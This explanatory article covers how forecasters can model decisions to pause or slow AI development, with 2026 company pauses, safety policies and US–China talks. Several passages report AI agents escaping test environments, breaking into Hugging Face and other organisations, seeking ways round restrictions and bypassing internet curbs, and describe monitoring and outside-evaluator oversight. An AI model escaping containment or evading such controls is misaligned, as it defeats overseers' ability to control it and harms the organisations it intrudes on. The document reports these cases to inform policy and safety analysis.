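# How AI forecasts model decisions to pause or continue AI development

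## What a pause decision is and who can make one

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, for instance when they could do all of a software company's programming. Most forecasters begin with quantities that have grown for years, such as the computing power used to train a model or the length of the tasks that models can finish. But company executives, governments, chip makers and researchers can each stop or slow some part of the work. Anyone who extends a trend line to 2030 assumes, often without saying so, that none of them will slow it much.

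To judge whether a pause is likely, a forecaster first has to know what would stop and who could order it. These questions were easier to overlook before 2026, when several leading developers paused parts of their work. That September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three American rivals, said that development needs to slow. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* listed the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump.

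### What the words mean

People who argue about pausing AI have often meant different things by "pause." In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about a pause among people who all thought AI was dangerous, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on the basics of what the word meant. Three years later, Ed Zitron, who runs the firm EZ Primary Research, said in an article on MyJoyOnline that "nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means."

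A pause stops a stated AI activity (training, internal use or release) for a set time or until the developer meets some condition. A slowdown, or pacing, is continued development at a deliberately reduced rate. The September proposals were mostly for slowdowns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked for enough time to make each model safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

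A pause is unilateral if one company or country stops while its rivals continue, and coordinated if several rivals stop together, by agreement or under a common rule. The difference matters because a unilateral pause can shrink the lead, which is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. Astral Codex Ten argued that if the United States paused for six months and China did not, China would catch up and little else would change, apart from whatever safety research the six months allowed. Companies face the same problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they all want a slowdown.

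Amodei ranked several possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves would be harder still. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reported that the most difficult would be a full pacing or pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development. A forecaster who asks whether countries will "coordinate on AI" could mean any of these four agreements.

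A trigger event is an incident or finding that prompts actors to reconsider whether to continue. The clearest recent case began in July 2026, when some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the breach forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei named the same incident as one of two things that changed his mind. The other was AI's gradually growing part in building the next generation of AI. A trigger can therefore be hard to date, which makes it hard to include in a model.

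A decision point is a moment in a scenario or model when a named actor makes a choice and the future branches. A much-discussed example is in *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of the future, written to be plausible and checkable. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), called it slightly "choose-your-own-adventure", because the story forks late, when a committee votes on whether to continue. Real developers tend to make separate decisions about separate activities rather than a single choice like that, and stopping one activity usually leaves the others running.

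### What can stop, and who controls it

| Activity | What it involves | Who can stop it | What continues after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The long first training run, on very large amounts of text and other data | The developer's executives and board; a government with legal power over them | Use and further training of existing models |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Later training, which rewards a model for completing tasks and shapes its behaviour | The same | Pre-training of the next model; use of finished ones |
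| Internal deployment | A company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release | Executives and the managers under them | Training, and release of other models |
| Release | Sale or publication of the model | Executives; governments, through market rules or export controls | Development and use inside the company |
| Chip supply | Production and sale of the processors that AI runs on | Chip makers, their suppliers, and the governments that license exports | Everything that runs on chips already sold |
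| Data-centre construction | New buildings, power and cooling for those chips | Local authorities, utilities, national governments, the companies that pay | Work in existing data centres |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) separates the first three rows, which look like one activity from outside, because the useful place to act depends on what already exists. It distinguishes the power to restrict training, post-training, and inference, which is the running of a finished model. If a developer has already trained a dangerous system, a ban on new training runs comes too late, and a government would have to restrict inference. Likewise, a company that stops pre-training but lets its best existing model go on doing research around the clock may not have paused what was driving progress.

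Executives have the widest reach. AP noted that in theory they could slow their own models at any time. Three large developers have written down when they would do so. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, compared their documents, which cover different rows of the table. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind promises to withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed, but only in two of the three competitive situations its policy describes. All three promises are voluntary.

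Governments have less legal power over AI development than the public debate suggests. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding stop requirements in seven. Three apply to an AI system in operation and the other four to a service or its use, so none covers the training of a new model. Only one binding provision applies to the general-purpose models on which such systems are built, and it covers their release. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no dedicated power to order a stop. In June 2026 its government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models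 from everyone.

Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm to see what, if anything, had halted the system while the harm was going on. In about 80% of them, nothing had. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from agency or executive orders, 41 from court orders, 34 from cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers, and 32 from technical cut-offs inside the system. Institutions therefore halted AI more often than technical cut-offs did. The exact split is approximate, because two language models did the first coding and agreed on the type of stop in about 80% of cases, and Perez's rules settled the rest. The incidents also concern systems already in use, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, so they don't show how often developers pause training.

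Restricting chip supply is slower but harder to get around. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which chip makers would, for perhaps ten years, produce only chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). The plan is appealing because it depends on few firms. Members of the group wrote in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint) that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. Barnett and colleagues add that rival states could check a production stop fairly easily, since chip factories are visible to satellites and detectable by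 their electricity use.

Restricting chips would take time to work, because developers would keep every training chip they already own until the old stock is phased out. When Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025, the relevant computing power looked set to grow tenfold within two years. If a pause covers training but not chips, hardware keeps improving while training runs are on hold, and companies can jump forward as soon as the pause ends. Astral Codex Ten calls this a compute overhang and counts it among the main objections to a six-month pause.

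Local councils and utilities can stop a data centre from being built by refusing it land, permits or a grid connection. The developer can then try another town, so a local ban delays capacity in one place and becomes a pause only if many places adopt it.

Staff cannot halt a project themselves, but they can refuse to work, leak information or resign. Under *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), a contractor who believed the work was dangerous could refuse to perform their own duties but could not halt the whole project. The President would have the authority to halt a training run, but would have to act through a designated person inside the project, because a data centre cut off from outside networks for security cannot have a remote off-switch. The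 proposal also sets a checkpoint between pre-training and post-training, before the project gives a model more abilities and permissions.

Outside such a scheme, employees influence these decisions mainly through pressure. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed a public letter in July 2026 on being able to pace development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Company heads reached their agreement in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity. His resignation may not have caused the agreement, and Amodei's essay gives other reasons.

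### Three ways a forecast can treat the decision

The simplest way to forecast AI development is to leave out the decision to pause. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has projected its measurements into the future by assuming that this length keeps doubling at a steady rate. The trend already reflects any pauses that happened while METR was measuring, so extending it assumes that future pauses will be about as rare and as short. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same trend and adds factors that might change it. The factors it lists as slowing progress are limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. These are all shortages, so they don't cover a decision to stop while chips and money are plentiful.

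Forecasters can also assume a particular decision. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave its dates as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". That makes them conditional forecasts, which give the probability or date of an outcome if some other event happens. The wording is honest, and the dates are useful because they estimate how soon the technology would permit something. They become misleading when a reader repeats them without the condition.

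A forecaster can also give the decision a probability. The overall chance of reaching a milestone by some year is then the average of two conditional forecasts, one with a pause and one without, weighted by the chance of each. This treatment is the most informative but also the most demanding, because the forecaster has to define "a pause". A two-week stop to one company's reinforcement learning and a ten-year stop to chip production would change a forecast by very different amounts. Forecasters often use a word instead of a number. AI 2027, in explaining why its role-play exercise starts late in the story, calls major government intervention "unlikely" before someone builds an automated research engineer. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%.

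### Why individual probabilities are not enough

A forecaster can have a good estimate of what each company will decide and still be badly wrong about what the companies do collectively. The following example and its figures are invented.

Four firms each have a 50% chance of pausing this year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four pause is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Now suppose that a shared trigger event, such as a serious accident, has a 50% chance of occurring. Each firm pauses with probability 90% if it occurs and 10% if it does not. Each firm's own chance is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1), which is still 50%. But the chance that all four pause is now

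(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.328,

or about 33%, more than five times as high. The chance that none of them pauses rises by the same amount. Mixed outcomes, in which some firms stop and others carry on, fall from 87.5% to about 34%. News also means more in the second case. Someone who learns that three of the firms have paused should put the fourth at about 90%, because the three pauses are strong evidence that the trigger occurred. With independent firms the fourth would stay at 50%.

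Links between firms can also make a joint pause less likely. Suppose that a pause by some firms makes it more profitable for the rest to continue, so that exactly two of the four stop every time. Each firm could still have a 50% chance of pausing, but all four would never pause together. If each firm's chance is 50%, the chance that all four pause can be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how their decisions are linked. A model of collective decisions therefore depends on the links between actors as well as each actor's inclination to pause.

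Some of the real links between developers' decisions are public. Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which would make one company's accident a trigger for all of them. When he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Other links favour continuing development. 80,000 Hours pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

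## What companies have paused, delayed and continued

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed parts of their work, usually citing safety or security. The table lists the main cases they have made public. It covers only decisions the companies made themselves, so it omits Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, which followed a government order.

| When | Company | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | How long, and how it ended |
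|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Its own decision | Release of Mythos, a top-of-the-range model | Sale of other models | About four months, until June |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI | The model looked for ways round restrictions | Internal deployment of a new long-running model | Sale of existing models | Unclear |
| July | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Research without those tools | OpenAI lifted the stop case by case |
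| August | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach; signs that the coming Astra model had critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Claude models' intrusions at three organisations | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks for the training environments |
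| September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Sale of existing models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Results of internal tests | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller research runs; product updates | At least six weeks, until January |
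| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | Weak protection against misuse | General release of some newer models | Updates to Mythos and Fable | Until its misuse filters improve |

### OpenAI

Before 20 July, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could pursue one objective through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI explained that this model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its test environment. Because the pause concerned internal use, outsiders learned of it only when OpenAI chose to write about it.

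OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of what followed the Hugging Face breach. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to harden its training environments and extend its monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about whether the models behaved as intended. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

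The breach was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that Astra, its next flagship, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, the highest danger level in its safety framework. Outsiders can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough, so it's hard to estimate from this case how often a breach alone leads to a pause.

Headlines can also overstate how much stopped. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests a general halt, but the article reports that OpenAI paused "some aspects" of training and continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. A bet on whether OpenAI would "pause training" in August could therefore have been settled either way.

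Staff well below OpenAI's executives also make some pause decisions under its new monitoring rules. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These pauses could be frequent and brief without anyone outside the company hearing of them. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies a lot by task. Because this use is ongoing, its effect is more like a slowdown than a pause.

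The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. But AP linked the pause to agents that had probed United States government websites over the summer, so the trigger is disputed even though the pause was well reported.

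OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted eleven days counting from the incident, or six counting from 25 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th, and adds that internal use of the models resumed on the same day as training.

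Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The company chose these conditions and judged for itself when it had met them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

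During the same pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, as reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic

Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June. In October Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary otherwise hostile to him. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

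The pre-training delay is different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

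StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called Anthropic's halt to pretraining a pause, while Amodei's own word was "delayed". In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay is compatible with that view because Anthropic stopped only one activity. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the essay's notes acknowledge that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

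Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to teams working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were due to follow. These transfers may slow the company even after the delay ends, since the engineers are unlikely to return to their old work as soon as pre-training starts.

Along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models but kept updating its Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up the building of the next. Amodei compared this to lowering the control rods in a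 nuclear reactor.

A six-week delay holds back more progress than it would have a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If all of Anthropic's progress had sped up that much, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks in late 2025. This conversion is rough because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

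### Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek

Several of their rivals had similar incidents and responded differently. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test. By mid-September Meta had delayed a Muse launch over what its head, Mark Zuckerberg, called safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU noted that Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Twelve days later Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first.

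SpaceXAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both released new models in August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to stop several kinds of work, but Google responded publicly to a comparable event four months later, and only after a journalist asked. A forecaster estimating the chance of a pause after a trigger event would therefore need a separate estimate for each company.

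### What companies promised and what they did

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company's models need as they become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3, which has been in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

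Nine months after that revision, Anthropic delayed its next model, even though Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A forecast based on the revision would have predicted fewer pauses. The delay went beyond what the company had promised in writing, which suggests that forecasters should not assume a company will do only what its policy requires.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge. When it seemed that Astra might reach the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development, the company paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and let others that met the new requirements continue. This partial pause did not clearly break the promise, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might have crossed the threshold. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)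 reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. A company that can revise its own rules while applying them has considerable discretion over what they require.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first on its own by committing to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, as far as compliance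 can be checked.

Amodei also said he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause because models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend it on alignment. The value of any pause depends heavily on whether he is right about how much research can achieve in that time.

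Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace development, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, also backed the idea. According to Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's own delay of Muse but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

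Anthropic and OpenAI have both since let evaluators in. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, because both have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and awkward. Limited access weakens any later pacing agreement, since Amodei had described the evaluators as the key to verifying that a company was keeping to it.

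In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to assess risks, including before they train a model or use it internally, to submit models to government or licensed outside testers, and to have embedded evaluators. He also wanted the law to limit the use of AI to improve itself, and suggested a grace period of about 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. Finally, he proposed that the law should slow the most advanced development. For this he preferred a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards, over a limit on the computing power that companies may use.

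On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed a movable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could control the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News noted that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also suggested tracking models' intelligence by how accurately they predict the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently. Until they agree on a method, it would be difficult to hold two companies to the same limit.

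### Do the pauses serve commercial ends?

Anthropic's stock-market listing gave people an obvious reason to argue about its motives for delaying pre-training. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day.

Karpf (2026) had raised the problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Anthropic was preparing to go public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, since a leading company can benefit from rules it believes in.

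In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Drawing on years of covering companies, Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas the argument over AI rules is happening in the open, before a public that is already wary of the industry. That makes capture less likely, though private lobbying can still go on alongside a public debate. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise it.

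Tech Trenches focused on whether the delay was real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see pre-training begin. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, so when it announced the delay five weeks later, it presented old information as a new act of restraint. It also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and was moving its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

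The prospectus is also the best evidence that Anthropic did delay something. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved the date. The share price is weak evidence for either side because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, and investors had known about the delay since October.

A commercial motive explains some of the choices. Protecting a model's weights from theft protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public, and delaying a model that has not begun training loses no sales this quarter. Profit explains OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because that model was due to go on sale within weeks. But a company that cared only about profit might also hold back a product that exceeded its instructions, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. The decisions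 made so far do not show whether companies are motivated by profit or by concern for safety. A forecaster may not need to know, because a sincere company under competitive pressure and a purely commercial one would both tend to choose short pauses that spare their current products.

### How long a company might stop while rivals continue

Seven of the ten cases in the table followed something a model had already done, so the rate of incidents is a reasonable starting point for predicting pauses. Pauses are harder to count than incidents because companies disclose them late, so the public count is a minimum. OpenAI took three weeks to announce that its September pause had ended, and Anthropic's delay appeared in a prospectus before it was in the news.

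Training pauses of known length have lasted from about a week to about six weeks. Anthropic held Mythos for four months, but the hold applied to release, and the company could keep working with the model. Companies have accepted these delays while rivals carried on. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay with proposals for shared standards.

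None of these pauses was long enough to test whether a company would give up its place in the race. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about a ninth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies. OpenAI said that its September pause, which lasted eleven days at most, had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A six-month pause would be more than sixteen times as long, but would probably do much more than sixteen times the harm, because at some point the company would lose its lead altogether, and with it customers, investors and staff.

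Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used rough numbers to explain why a company worried about AI might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. A 20% chance of disaster is alarming, but stopping alone would raise it to 40%. They would prefer that everyone slow down together, but if that is impossible, they keep going. The argument depends on their belief that they are safer than their rivals, and the leaders of several companies can believe this at the same time.

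Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if he concluded that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objected that Amodei did not explain why he believes it can, or how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also pointed out that the fear of authoritarian states getting ahead is an argument against a unilateral pause, and asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would help forecasters a lot. If he would welcome such a pause, the main obstacle on Anthropic's side is the lack of an agreement. If he would still oppose it, an agreement between governments would have to overcome resistance from the company that has argued most publicly for slowing down.

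## What governments and researchers have decided

A slowdown covering every leading developer would need the support of the United States, where most of them are based. President Trump has ruled it out, saying at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Five months earlier, however, his government had forced a developer to take two new models off the market.

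### The United States

The Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after Anthropic launched them. The ban on foreign nationals covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

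Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request carried considerable weight because the government had just shut off a competitor's newest product. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that officials forced the company to delay the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers, because its capabilities resembled those that had led to the Anthropic order.

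Both steps delayed access to finished models, but the companies could still train new ones. In principle, an export-control order covering a model still in training could take a company's foreign researchers off the project. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the June order as an escalation with consequences for developing AI as well as deploying it.

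Such orders are hard to forecast. Nolan reported that the administration had restricted and released models with few rules and little transparency, so outsiders cannot look up what level of capability would trigger another order. Anthropic objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

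On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agrees to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to make a board committee responsible for making sure staff fix any problems.

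None of these commitments requires a company to stop or slow development. A company might still pause if an audit found a serious enough problem, but the decision would be its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so two companies could pass different audits. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. The signatories left room for later legislation, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

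On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition by 28 November. The name change does not affect development, but the definition could matter later because any law that limits development has to specify which systems it covers. In Congress, the bill Anthropic has been promoting was still a draft in October.

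The federal measure that most directly affects training targets China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He also argued that American companies must keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

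Chip controls affect the chance of a slowdown in two opposite ways. They could lengthen the American lead, which would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But they also give China a reason to suspect that any joint limit the United States proposes is another attempt to hold it back.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in Washington in September to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

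It is unclear whether that meeting took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither AsiaOne's report nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a separate session where specialists exchanged testing methods.

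The main result Bessent announced was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This limits how armed forces use the technology but not how fast companies develop it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The two fuller accounts mention nothing under that name, so a forecaster should not count it as a separate commitment without better evidence.

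Bessent had said that the two governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but after the summit The Straits Times reported only that they had agreed in principle to explore one, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. A working channel would not slow development by itself, but it could spread news of a trigger event and so make it more likely that both countries reconsider at the same time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that the summits should be judged by whether their agreements become working arrangements. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

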